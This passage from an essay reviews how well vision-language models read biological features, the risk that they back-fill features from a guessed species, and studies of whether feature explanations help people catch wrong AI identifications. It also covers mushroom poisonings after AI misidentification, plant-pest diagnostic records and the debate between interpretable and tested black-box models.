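The design depends on accurate answers about single characters. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced Bio-VQA, a set of 1.86 million questions about 217,000 images of organisms, and tested 18 open-weight models with 3.75 to 38.4 billion parameters. On average, the models gave the right phylum (a very broad group, such as animals with a backbone and their close relatives) for 72% of images, but the right scientific name for only 12%. The best model gave the right scientific name for 27%. BioCLIP-2, a specialist model for identifying species, did so for 54%, though its training data included the collection the test images came from.

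The models recognised more species than they could name unprompted. They were right 4% of the time when asked for an organism's common name, and 64.5% of the time when choosing from four options. A model may therefore associate a photograph with a species and its typical features even if it can't produce the name, so poor naming doesn't rule out back-filling.

The questions about characters used only photographs of birds, from the same CUB collection that researchers use to test bottleneck models. Rayeed and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, so that for a brown wing "red" scored better than "green", and then corrected for guessing:

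score = (average similarity − similarity expected by chance) / (1 − similarity expected by chance)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. These scores are not percentages of correct answers.

| Questions about birds | Average score of 18 models |
|---|---|
| State of a character, such as wing colour | 0.574 |
| Name of the bird | 0.502 |
| Most prominent character | 0.495 |
| Body parts: where they are and which are visible | 0.370 |

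The models did best on questions like those in a key, but the highest score for character states was only 0.645. One of the hardest tasks in the last row was identifying which of several body parts were visible, with an average score of 0.341. That is a serious weakness for a system that relies on the answer "not visible". If the model doesn't detect that the base of a stem is outside the picture, the program will treat a guess about the sac as an observation.

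Rayeed and colleagues suggest a possible reason for the difference between character states and body parts. A model might recognise a cardinal at a glance and then answer that its wing is red, because cardinals are red. Knowing the species doesn't help it answer which eye is visible. They didn't test this explanation, but the process it describes is back-filling.

One comparison in their results suggests otherwise. Qwen3-VL-32B and Molmo2-8B scored almost the same on character states (0.644 and 0.643), although Qwen was much better at naming the birds (0.731 against 0.330). If both models had inferred the characters from the names, Molmo should have scored lower on character states. Molmo may have recognised birds that it couldn't name, so this is only weak evidence that it read the characters from the photographs.

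The clearest sign that models were answering from memory came from a beetle measurement task. The models had to measure the length or width of a beetle's wing cases in photographs that included a scale bar, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 20% of the true value. Giving the same fixed length and fixed width for every photograph would have been right 41% of the time, and 15 of the 18 models did worse. Their answers varied far too little between beetles, and Rayeed and colleagues conclude that the models recalled a typical size instead of measuring. Many keys require measurements, and a typical size can't separate a small species from a large one.

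These results don't show what the best current systems can do, because Rayeed and colleagues tested no closed models, which include the leading commercial ones, and didn't allow any written reasoning before the answer. Larger models, or the same models with time to reason, might read characters much better. But a forager's photographs may be harder than those in a curated collection. Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* that every model they tested, including a specialist, was 10 to 27 percentage points less accurate on field images than on clean ones.

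*VLM4Bio* (Maruf, Daw and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a gap between stating a character and locating it. GPT-4V, an early vision-language model, correctly answered 82% of questions about fish characters and 62% of questions about bird characters. When it had to choose which of four boxes contained a given part, it was right 29% of the time for fish and 8% for birds, where guessing would have given 25%. Some of the fish questions, such as whether the fish had an eye, were easy to answer without the image.

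### Systems that name species from written features

Two existing systems come closer to the design than an ordinary assistant does, but neither follows a key. The first separates observation from naming. Lesperance, Ratnasingham and Taylor (2025), in *Taxonomic Reasoning for Rare Arthropods*, had GPT-4o describe a photograph of an insect, spider or other arthropod in detail without naming the species. The system used this description to find matching passages from Wikipedia and Wikispecies. A second copy of GPT-4o, which did not see the photograph, then used the description and the passages to classify the animal as specifically as it could with confidence.

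The researchers tested the system on 951 images of threatened or near-threatened species and compared it with GPT-4o working directly from the photographs.

| Rank | Named from the description: images attempted | Accuracy | Named from the photograph: images attempted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 419 | 93% | 849 | 87% |
| Genus | 89 | 84% | 459 | 53% |
| Species | 43 | 51% | 159 | 16% |

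The system that worked from descriptions gave far fewer names, but those names were more often correct. It may have attempted only the easier images, so the table doesn't prove that descriptions lead to better identifications. It does show that the system could stop at the family when it lacked evidence for a genus, as a careful user of a key would.

The second model could learn about the animal in the photograph only from the first model's description. But the first model may have recognised the animal and described what it knew about the species. This seems to have happened in one example the researchers give. The first model was told to describe only what was visible, but its description of a yellow garden spider included theories about why the spider decorates its web.

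Lesperance and colleagues report high "faithfulness" scores, by which they mean the share of claims in the final text that the retrieved passages support. They didn't score whether the descriptions matched the photographs. They also didn't test whether changing a described feature changed the name, which would be easy to do on this system.

The second system, *DeepTaxon* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), compares the specimen with likely candidates, as an expert might after narrowing down the options. A search program first finds the 16 species whose photographs look most similar to the specimen's. A vision-language model then receives four photographs and the scientific name of each candidate, writes a comparison, and either picks a candidate or answers that none fits.

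On a test with 10,000 species, the model picked the right species 60% of the time. Always choosing the most similar species would have been right 35% of the time, and the right species was among the 16 candidates 80% of the time. The model could also reject every candidate, just as a good key provides an exit for species it doesn't cover. When the species was missing from the collection, the model rejected all the candidates for 49% of flower photographs but only 16% of butterfly photographs.

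Wang and colleagues say experts can trace which features drove each decision. Their evidence is two worked examples. In one, an untrained model rejected the correct bird, a white-plumed honeyeater, on the grounds that similar birds usually sit in trees, not on wires. The trained model cited the yellow head, greyish body and white collar, and chose correctly.

The better explanation doesn't show that those features determined the choice, and the training did little to encourage faithful comparisons. The model first learned from comparisons written by another model, and the researchers kept each one whose final answer was right. In a second stage, they rewarded correct answers and the required format. A comparison with invented features would have earned the full reward if it followed the format and ended in the right name. The researchers didn't test whether changing the comparison would change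 the answer.

Names may also be easier for such models to use than descriptions. Khan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the image-and-text model CLIP on two sets of bird photographs in *VR-RAG*. When the list of possible species grew from those in each set to 11,202, CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points with names and 34 with written descriptions. They got better results by combining several models, comparing photographs as well as text, and shortening each species' Wikipedia article to about 76 words on its visible features. Such summaries could be a starting point for a multi-access key, once someone had checked them.

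### Testing for back-filled answers

The easiest test is to ask the model about a feature that the photograph doesn't show. The tester sends the forager's first picture, taken from above, and asks whether there is a sac around the base. The only correct answer is "not visible", so any other answer is a guess. Models have described images that nobody had attached, so a developer shouldn't assume that a model will pass. The test also needs photographs that do show the sac, because otherwise a model that always answered "not visible" would get a perfect score.

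In normal use, the program should keep the candidate names, the key and the forager's opinion from the model. To measure how much a name matters, the tester can ask the same questions with no name, with the right name and with a wrong one. If the model reports a bare stem for a straw mushroom, but a ring when the question calls the mushroom a death cap, the name has changed an answer that should depend only on the photograph. Hendricks and colleagues saw this happen when their system described a cliff swallow in the colours of a painted bunting. Even if a supplied name doesn't change the model's answers, the model may still recognise the species and rely on its own guess.

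If the model answers all the questions in one conversation, its earlier answers become part of its input and may influence the later ones. For example, after reporting pink spores and a sac, it may be more likely to report a bare stem. The tester can check for this by asking the questions in different orders, and one at a time in new conversations, with enough repetitions to allow for chance. If the answers depend on the order, the program should start a new conversation for each question. If they don't, back-filling is still possible, since a model that recognises the species from the photograph can make the same guess every time.

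A second model or a person can answer each question in the key without knowing the proposed name or the other answers. They should see only the relevant part of the photograph, such as the upper stem, so that they can't easily recognise the mushroom. This matters most for a second model, which may otherwise make the same guess as the first. A person who knows nothing about mushrooms can't fill in typical features from memory, but may misunderstand the question. If the answers disagree, someone should examine the specimen again, because the disagreement doesn't by itself show who was wrong.

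These tests reveal most when the specimen is unusual for its species. A model that back-fills will do well on a death cap with a ring and badly on one that has lost it, because in both cases it reports the ring that death caps usually have. The tester can compare its error rates on the two groups. Photographs of unusual specimens may also be harder to read, so the comparison should subtract any increase in errors among people who answer the same questions blind:

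back-filling gap = (model's errors on unusual specimens − model's errors on typical ones) − (people's errors on unusual specimens − people's errors on typical ones)

For example, suppose the model is wrong about the ring for 5% of typical death caps and 45% of those without a ring, while people are wrong for 5% and 10%. The model's error rate rises by 40 percentage points and people's by 5, so the gap is 35 points, and back-filling is a likely explanation for it. The tester can calculate the gap for each character, and the program can then send questions about characters with a large gap to the forager instead of the model.

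## Do stated features help people catch wrong identifications?

A keyed record can expose a wrong name, but only if somebody compares it with the mushroom. People often accept a machine's answer without checking it, which researchers call over-reliance when the answer is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

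The radiologists could see the mammograms, so they could have disagreed with the wrong suggestions. Stated features might have helped them do so by indicating where to look and what they should find there, but might also have made the suggestions more convincing.

### What makes an explanation checkable

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Their goal is complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. An explanation that only persuades people to follow a more accurate AI can raise their scores, but it can't make the pair outperform the AI alone.

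Their main example is a maze. Finding a route to the exit may take a long time, but if an AI draws one, a person can quickly follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Someone who always recognises a right answer, and solves the problem alone when the AI is wrong, will be right with probability

A + (1 − A) × H

where A is the AI's accuracy and H is the person's. Even an AI that is right only 10% of the time would then raise a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%.

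Most explanations are less useful than the line through the maze. A common kind highlights the words or measurements that influenced the AI most. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The review does contain that praise, but it ends by calling the film terrible. A reader can confirm that the highlighted words are in the review without learning whether the answer is right. An AI can also give a right answer for a bad reason, and a reader who notices the bad reason may reject the answer.

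Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In 24 of them, the explanations did not allow people to verify the AI's answer. People working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone in only three of these 24, and in those three they also did so when they saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. In the other five comparisons, the explanations did allow verification, and people working with the AI always outperformed both. But Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published, so this supports their theory less strongly than a new experiment would.

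In a variant of the maze with three exits, the AI must say which exit is nearest. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the route to one exit would not help, because the person would still have to find the other two. Drawing the shortest route to each exit would help. A list of features that fit the straw mushroom is like a route to one exit. The forager also needs to know which features would fit a death cap, and a couplet describes both mushrooms.

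The time a check takes also matters. The forager can look at the gills in a few seconds, but a spore print takes hours, so people may skip the check that would best distinguish the two mushrooms.

### Accuracy, confidence and trust in melanoma diagnosis

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested a system that based its diagnoses on named features. They asked 14 dermatologists to mark features such as grey patterns and white lines on 3,611 images of melanomas and nevi (moles). A neural network learned to detect these features, and the system diagnosed melanoma whenever it found at least two typical of melanoma. It listed the features in words and outlined them on the image.

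In the study's three phases, 116 clinicians made diagnoses first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis, features and level of confidence. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of nevi that they diagnosed correctly.

| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis with features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
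| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The diagnosis alone raised accuracy by about six percentage points. The features added less than one point, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they increased the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%, and both increases were significant.

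Clinicians also agreed with the system slightly more often when it was wrong. That increase could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +10.9 points), but the result gives no sign that the features helped them catch errors.

When the clinicians and the system agreed on melanoma, trust tended to be higher if the features the clinician had chosen in the first phase were similar to the system's. But a clinician and a system that cite the same features can still make the same mistake.

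The last phase added written features, outlines and confidence together, so Chanda and colleagues could not separate their effects. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a small gain in accuracy. Its 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, and their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with feature-based explanations than with a standard AI.

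### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Higher accuracy doesn't show that people caught more errors, because they may only have accepted more right answers. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) separated the two effects using three sets of tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. People and the AI together did better than either did alone, but explanations did not increase this benefit. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

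Later results are mixed. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy was 83.8% in the group that saw explanations and 79.1% in the group that saw only the AI's answer. Both groups detected disease at the same rate, 90.4%, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms on healthy lungs.

The email study by Bogani and colleagues found that a list of features helped people reject wrong answers, but their bird study found no such benefit. In the bird study, 342 people each classified 10 photographs as one of two kinds of sparrow. The AI was right about eight of them. It displayed features such as a striped chest, and participants had learned which species each feature indicated.

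| What participants saw | Correct, all photographs | Correct when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 73% | 74% |
| AI's answer | 79% | 85% |
| AI's answer and features | 82% | 90% |
| AI's answer and features they could change | 83% | 89% |

These figures imply that people working alone correctly identified about 69% of the sparrows that the AI got wrong. People who saw the AI's answer got only a little over half of these right, and seeing a fixed list of features as well made almost no difference. People who could change the features got 60% right. None of these differences was statistically significant, but each group judged only about 170 photographs that the AI had misidentified, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

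The participants may have been better at catching errors in the emails because they already knew something about fraudulent messages, whereas few people know how to tell a Le Conte's sparrow from a Savannah sparrow.

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) shows how accurate features can mislead. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students judged an AI's findings on chest X-rays. Each saw 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with written reasons and 20 with both. The AI was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, whether or not the AI's finding was correct.

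Averaged over all cases, the four conditions gave similar results. But when the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy was 6.2 percentage points lower with written reasons than with heat maps, and 7.3 points lower than with both together. Participants were most easily misled when the finding was wrong but the written reasons were largely correct. In those cases, they were about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.

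The assistant could mislead a forager in the same way by calling a death cap a straw mushroom and citing the sac at its base, which both species have.

Participants preferred the written reasons to the other kinds of explanation. They also thought the AI with heat maps was less accurate than the one with written reasons, although both used the same classifier. People's opinions of an explanation are evidently a poor guide to whether it helps them.

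*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations on 501 people who used an AI's help to decide which mushrooms to pick. One group saw Grad-CAM heat maps, another saw similar photographs, and a third saw named concepts that the researchers had matched to patterns inside the network. Similar photographs improved decisions the most. The effects varied from mushroom to mushroom, and explanations worked best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a right one.

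This experiment is the closest to the forager's situation, but its concepts were not features from a published identification key, so it doesn't show how people would have done with a list such as "white spores, ring, sac". Photographs also have an advantage for beginners, who can compare whole mushrooms without learning any terms.

### Ways to prompt a check

People may look for evidence more carefully if they have to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that require this kind of effort. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which such designs reduced over-reliance. Fok and Weld point out that these designs also take time and effort, and may annoy users.

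In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians first answered written questions about skin diseases alone. They then saw a language model's answer with passages from medical sources, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own.

Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they disagreed with the model, their response depended heavily on whether they thought at least one passage supported its answer.

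| Situation | At least one passage seemed to support the model | No passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician switched to the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians almost always resisted the model's wrong answer when the evidence looked irrelevant, but usually gave up a right answer when the evidence seemed to support the model's mistake. They did this even though they had answered first and examined the passages.

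The second row is based on only 48 decisions. The researchers did not choose at random which answers had convincing passages, so questions with misleading evidence may have been harder in other ways. Because every physician answered first, the experiment doesn't show how much that step helped.

A mushroom identification program could ask the forager, "Is there a ring on the stem?" before showing the model's answer to the same question. The forager would then have to look at the stem without knowing the model's answer, and a disagreement would show which feature to check again. This seems more promising than asking a beginner to guess the species first, but none of these experiments tested it.

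Another way to involve people is to let them correct the AI's features. In the sparrow study, participants changed 33% of the features that the AI had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right, so they recognised some of its mistakes. They answered correctly for 88% of the photographs where they changed a feature, compared with 79% of the others. But 35% of the participants who could change features never did, and those who did may have been more accurate because they were paying more attention.

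Interaction can also lead people away from a right answer. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024) let users choose which parts of a bird the AI compared. In one case, a user's choice changed the AI's answer from rufous hummingbird, which was correct, to Anna's hummingbird. Such changes made users more likely to reject the correct name.

**Showing the closest alternative.** If accurate features mislead people because other candidates share them, a program can show the features that distinguish its proposed identification from the closest alternative. For the forager, it could show "pink spores, no ring" beside "white spores, usually a ring", with a photograph of each mushroom. Fok and Weld describe a related approach in which the AI presents evidence for and against several options without recommending one. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) proposes using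 language models as devil's advocates that challenge an AI's explanation instead of making it sound more plausible.

Experts may not like explanations that rule out alternatives. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), participants often explained a diagnosis by excluding others, but experts gave these explanations low scores. The low scores are only weak evidence against such explanations, since the clinicians in the X-ray experiment preferred the written reasons that misled them.

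Showing where each piece of evidence comes from may also help. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested explanations that extracted relevant parts of the evidence for a factual claim and explained how they led to the AI's verdict. People who saw these explanations did not rely on wrong advice more than people who saw no explanation. The study warns that a system could still mislead people by selecting evidence that favours one side.

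### Who can check

Checking requires knowledge of the task as well as access to the evidence. Fok and Weld note that even someone checking a maze solution must know what counts as a valid path. A forager who doesn't know that a death cap's ring can fall off will think a bare stem rules out the species.

Experience helped in several of the experiments. In the melanoma study, clinicians with more experience examining skin under magnification tended to gain slightly more from the features. Those who rarely did such examinations had the highest accuracy with the diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell the most when the features appeared. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a similar contrast in Xu and colleagues' experiments on skin diagnosis. Lay people who saw explanations relied more on the AI when it was wrong, while experienced physicians were better at resisting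 wrong advice.

Laypeople can benefit from AI explanations when the evidence is in a form they understand, such as a written radiology report, which takes less training to read than an X-ray. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology reports*, asked 4,302 people to classify written reports as normal or abnormal, and AI explanations improved their performance.

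Novices may be able to judge many characters well enough, but they often don't know which ones matter. In the plant survey by Wäldchen and colleagues, novices chose the right state almost as often as experienced people. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), a study of people who use a bird identification app, one participant objected to an explanation based on a bird's feet: "Very few bird species are differentiated based on their feet." Someone who didn't know this might have checked the feet, found that they matched and accepted the name.

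A good key supplies this knowledge by asking only about characters that separate the remaining species. But it doesn't help a novice who can't judge the decisive character, such as whether a few shreds on a stem are the remains of a ring. The program should then ask about a different character or send the specimen to an expert, because the novice's agreement would add little evidence that the identification is correct.

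Similar species are hard to tell apart even when people see comparisons. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) lists the birds that confused its participants most. With one classifier, 21 users failed to reject the label "western gull" for a California gull, and 12 failed to reject "American crow" for a fish crow.

Experts make these mistakes too. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports a survey of 33 physicians, half of whom trusted false diagnoses across the kinds of explanation tested. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

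People may also fail to object when a faithful explanation reveals a bad reason. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed participants a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Sets of example images revealed which features the AI used. Participants generally didn't mind if it used the irrelevant background, and sometimes preferred that it did. A forager who learns that a classifier relies on the lawn might not see this as a warning unless the explanation also includes the fact that both mushrooms can grow in grass.

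### A list of features or a keyed record

None of these experiments compared a list of features with a keyed record. The melanoma system came close because it reached its diagnosis by counting features, but clinicians saw the features it had found, not a series of questions that ruled out one diagnosis after another. The sparrow study used features that pointed to one species or the other, but the AI combined them in a weighted sum.

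A keyed record might work better because it shows the alternatives at each step and marks the characters that nobody could see. It might also work worse, because eight steps take longer to check than three features and people may check less when the record looks rigorous. The woodlouse experiment showed that people can be confident in a wrong name even after following a key themselves.

Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to see only the name the AI gives, the name with a list of features, or the name with a keyed record that contains the same features. A fourth group could answer each question in the record before seeing the AI's answer. The main measure should be how often people reject wrong names. Researchers should also measure how often people reject right names, because someone who rejected every name would catch every error.

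The wrong names should include some supported by accurate features that other species share, some by misread features, and some by features the model filled in to fit its first guess. People also need real specimens or enough photographs to check the features that decide the identification. Otherwise, the experiment would measure only how convincing each format looks.

Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. In the email study, a list of features raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 55% to 68%. An 80% chance of detecting a difference that large between two groups would require about 216 independent judgements of wrong names in each group. With two wrong names per person, that means at least 108 people per group, and more if some people are consistently better than others at catching mistakes.

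## Should high-stakes identification require a keyed, checkable record?

In June 2026, a person in China fell ill after Doubao, a popular AI assistant, misidentified mushrooms picked in a housing compound. 罗 (2026), in *抖音副总裁李亮回应“豆包误判蘑菇致用户中毒”*, reports the company's account for the Beijing News. According to Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin Group, Doubao identified the mushrooms as shaggy ink caps (*Coprinus comatus*), which are edible. In the same reply, it warned that they were very easy to confuse with the poisonous false parasol (*Chlorophyllum molybdites*) and that a picture alone could not rule out poisonous look-alikes. It also strongly advised against eating them if they were wild.

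The warning was right, but it didn't keep the user safe. Someone who picks mushrooms between apartment blocks may not think of them as wild. A spore print could have separated the two species, since shaggy ink caps drop black spores and false parasols drop greenish ones.

大皖+'s *“经AI认证为无毒”，一人吃完野蘑菇进了ICU* (2026) describes a man in Zhuji, in eastern China, who also fell ill that summer after eating wild mushrooms that an AI had called non-toxic. His muscles began to break down and his kidneys failed, but he recovered after intensive care. In November, the state broadcaster CCTV reported that a family of three in Guizhou had fallen ill in July after an AI gave them the same answer.

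A mushroom specialist described to CCTV some features that a phone photograph easily misses. White termite mushrooms, which are edible, resemble a deadly *Amanita*, but they have no ring and grow from a long, root-like base that reaches down to an insect nest. A poisonous mushroom that looks like the oyster mushroom glows in the dark.

### Warnings and error rates

Governments now warn people not to rely on these tools. In September 2026, South Korean authorities advised against eating any wild mushroom found on an autumn hike. 서울신문's *‘GPT’도 구분 못하는 야생독버섯…산에서 만나는 버섯, ‘채취 불가’* (2026) reports that only 418 of the country's 2,389 native species are edible, and that many species look so alike that even experts confuse them. *Mushroom picking* (2026), from the French government's Service-Public, reports nearly 500 mushroom poisonings in September alone. Poison centres found that recognition apps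 had contributed to some of them.

The problem is older than today's AI assistants. *Mushrooming Risk*, a 2024 report by the US consumer group Public Citizen, collects earlier cases, including that of an Ohio man who needed emergency treatment in 2022 after an app identified poisonous mushrooms from his back yard as edible. It also describes an Australian test of three apps on photographs of 78 mushrooms, in which the best app named 49% correctly. For poisonous species, the American Academy of Clinical Toxicology puts accuracy at 30% to 44%, depending on the app.

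Newer tools are more accurate, but still not accurate enough for deciding whether to eat a mushroom. South Gippsland Sentinel-Times' *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* describes a test of 12 tools on more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 species. The best tool was wrong almost one time in seven, and the worst was wrong more than nine times in ten.

Apps played a role in only 30 (1.6%) of the 1,923 mushroom poisonings that French poison centres recorded in the second half of 2022, according to The Connexion (2023). That share doesn't show how risky it is to follow an app, because nobody knows how many people ate mushrooms that an app had named correctly, or avoided poisonous ones because of an app.

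Most developers have responded with warnings. When a Chinese reporter tried several leading assistants in August 2026, all of them replied that they couldn't reliably identify poisonous mushrooms. Such a warning is true, but if it accompanies every wild mushroom, it can't help a forager tell a right identification from a wrong one. A keyed record might, because it lists each question about the specimen, the state observed, the evidence for it and the rule that leads to the name.

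### How plant health laboratories record an identification

Laboratories that identify quarantine pests already face a similar requirement. When an inspector finds a beetle in a wooden pallet, the importing country may turn the cargo away depending on the beetle's species. The exporter may dispute the identification, so the importing country needs evidence that another laboratory can examine.

The International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), a treaty on plant pests, has a standard for diagnosing them, ISPM 27, which its governing body adopted in 2006. According to IPPC's *ispm 27* (2014), the standard's protocols describe methods for the official diagnosis of pests that matter to international trade, and give at least the minimum requirements for a reliable diagnosis. Each protocol covers one pest or group of pests and explains how to detect it, how to identify it and which records to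 keep.

The protocols include methods chosen for their sensitivity (how rarely they miss the pest), specificity (how rarely they mistake something else for it) and reproducibility. Cost, speed and the skill required also matter. ISPM 27 allows the balance to vary with the purpose. Speed and cost may matter most in routine tests for a pest that is already widespread, while the first discovery of a pest in a country may call for highly specific and reproducible methods.

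The laboratory has to record the sample's reference number, the host plant, the place of origin, the methods it used and the result of each. If it identified the pest by its physical form, the record should include measurements, drawings or photographs of the diagnostic features where relevant. The record also names the laboratory and, where appropriate, the person responsible. If the result could affect another country, the laboratory keeps the specimen or other test material for at least a year.

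*Diagnostic Protocol 27. Diagnostic Protocols for Regulated Pests* (Douglas, Cognato and Barr, 2018) covers the 11 regulated species of *Ips*, bark beetles that attack conifers and are a major cause of detained shipments. Adult *Ips* have spines along the edges of a hollow at the rear of the wing cases. The European spruce bark beetle has four on each side, and the third is the largest. A second specialist can recount the spines on the same beetle or in a good photograph.

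Some pests have no visible features. According to *Adoption of International Standards for Phytosanitary Measures* (2026), one of the protocols that the IPPC circulated to governments in 2025 covers pospiviroids, tiny loops of genetic material that infect plants. Laboratories identify these by molecular tests, so the record contains test results and controls instead of spines and colours, but another laboratory can still repeat the work.

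ISPM 27 doesn't require the laboratory to log every couplet, as a full keyed record would, but someone may have to keep the specimen as well as the record. It has no rule about how the taxonomist first came to suspect a particular species. The record has to justify the name, but it doesn't have to describe the taxonomist's thinking.

The standard is therefore a good precedent for checkable evidence, but not for faithful explanation. It also depends on trained staff, microscopes and an opposing party with a reason to check. Its long use shows that laboratories can work this way, but doesn't show how many errors the records prevent.

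### Rudin's case for interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a 2019 article by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, contains the best-known argument for a stricter rule. Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models whose reasoning anyone can follow, instead of adding explanations to opaque ones.

Her first reason is that a separate explanation can't match the model completely. If it did, nobody would need the original model. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are can't fully trust either the explanation or the model.

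Rudin also argues that interpretable models usually don't have to be less accurate. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicts arrests about as well. She also argues more generally that if a dataset allows many different models to reach nearly the same accuracy, at least one of them is likely to be simple enough to understand.

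A keyed record would also help people catch mistakes in the input. A person who knows that a score depends on the number of previous offences can notice that a clerk typed the wrong number. Similarly, if the forager knows that the assistant's rule depends on the spore print, a glance at the print can show that the assistant has the colour wrong.

A medical case from the 1990s, which Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, supports this view. Researchers trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. A model made of readable rules learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma had done better because doctors treated them more intensively, so a hospital that relied on the rule to send them home would have endangered them. A neural network was more accurate, but the researchers decided not to use it because it might have learned the same pattern, or others that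 nobody had noticed.

Rudin's proposals are more moderate than her paper's title. For certain high-stakes decisions, she would prohibit a black box only where an interpretable model performs equally well. As a weaker alternative, she would require anyone who sells a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This would make developers look for an interpretable model before they claim that none is good enough.

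Photographs are the hardest case for her argument. Age and previous offences are already meaningful inputs, whereas a network has to detect "sac at the base" from pixels, and nobody can follow that network in the same way. Bottleneck models have the right structure for her purpose, but on the standard bird photographs their scores for a wing were often based on the head. A rule that required only an interpretable structure would allow such a model, even though the reason the model gives the user is false.

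### The case for tested accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, also from 2019. He points out that doctors often use treatments they can't fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a full account of its effects. They had good reason to prescribe both drugs because they had seen that they worked.

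London also argues that a convincing explanation can do harm. Medicine's theories about disease are often incomplete or wrong, and doctors have used treatments that made sense in theory until trials showed they didn't help. Patients would be worse off if regulators preferred an explainable system to a more accurate one. He wants regulators to require careful tests of accuracy and to approve a system only for the task and conditions in which it passed.

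In their 2021 article *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam conclude that heat maps and similar methods can't reassure a doctor about an individual patient. A bright area on a chest X-ray may contain both signs of disease and irrelevant detail, and the doctor has to guess which the network used. Doctors tend to assume that it used what they would have used. Ghassemi and her colleagues still recommend explanations to developers who are looking for faults, but they would protect patients through thorough testing, including tests at hospitals that did not supply the training data.

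Suppose a clinic examines 10,000 lesions, of which 200 are melanomas. An opaque classifier detects 95% of the melanomas and misses 10, while one that decides through named features detects 90% and misses 20. To make up the difference, the features would have to help doctors find at least 10 of the missed melanomas without making them overlook others. A regulator couldn't assume this would happen, because in the experiments on melanoma, features raised doctors' confidence much more than their accuracy.

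The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Like Rudin, Ghassemi and colleagues reject explanations added to a finished black box. London is concerned with models that are more accurate than their interpretable rivals, and Rudin's main proposal doesn't prohibit those. They disagree about how often such an advantage in accuracy exists and how far a test result can be trusted in new conditions.

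The second point matters especially for mushrooms, because a classifier may pass a test in one country and fail in another where the poisonous look-alikes are different. This seems to have happened in the Australian test, where some apps misidentified toxic Australian mushrooms as similar edible species from North America. London's rule would cover this if the developer had to test the app in every region where people use it, but that would be difficult for an assistant available everywhere. A record that listed the species considered would at least show an Australian forager that the local look-alike was missing.

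### Experts who name at sight

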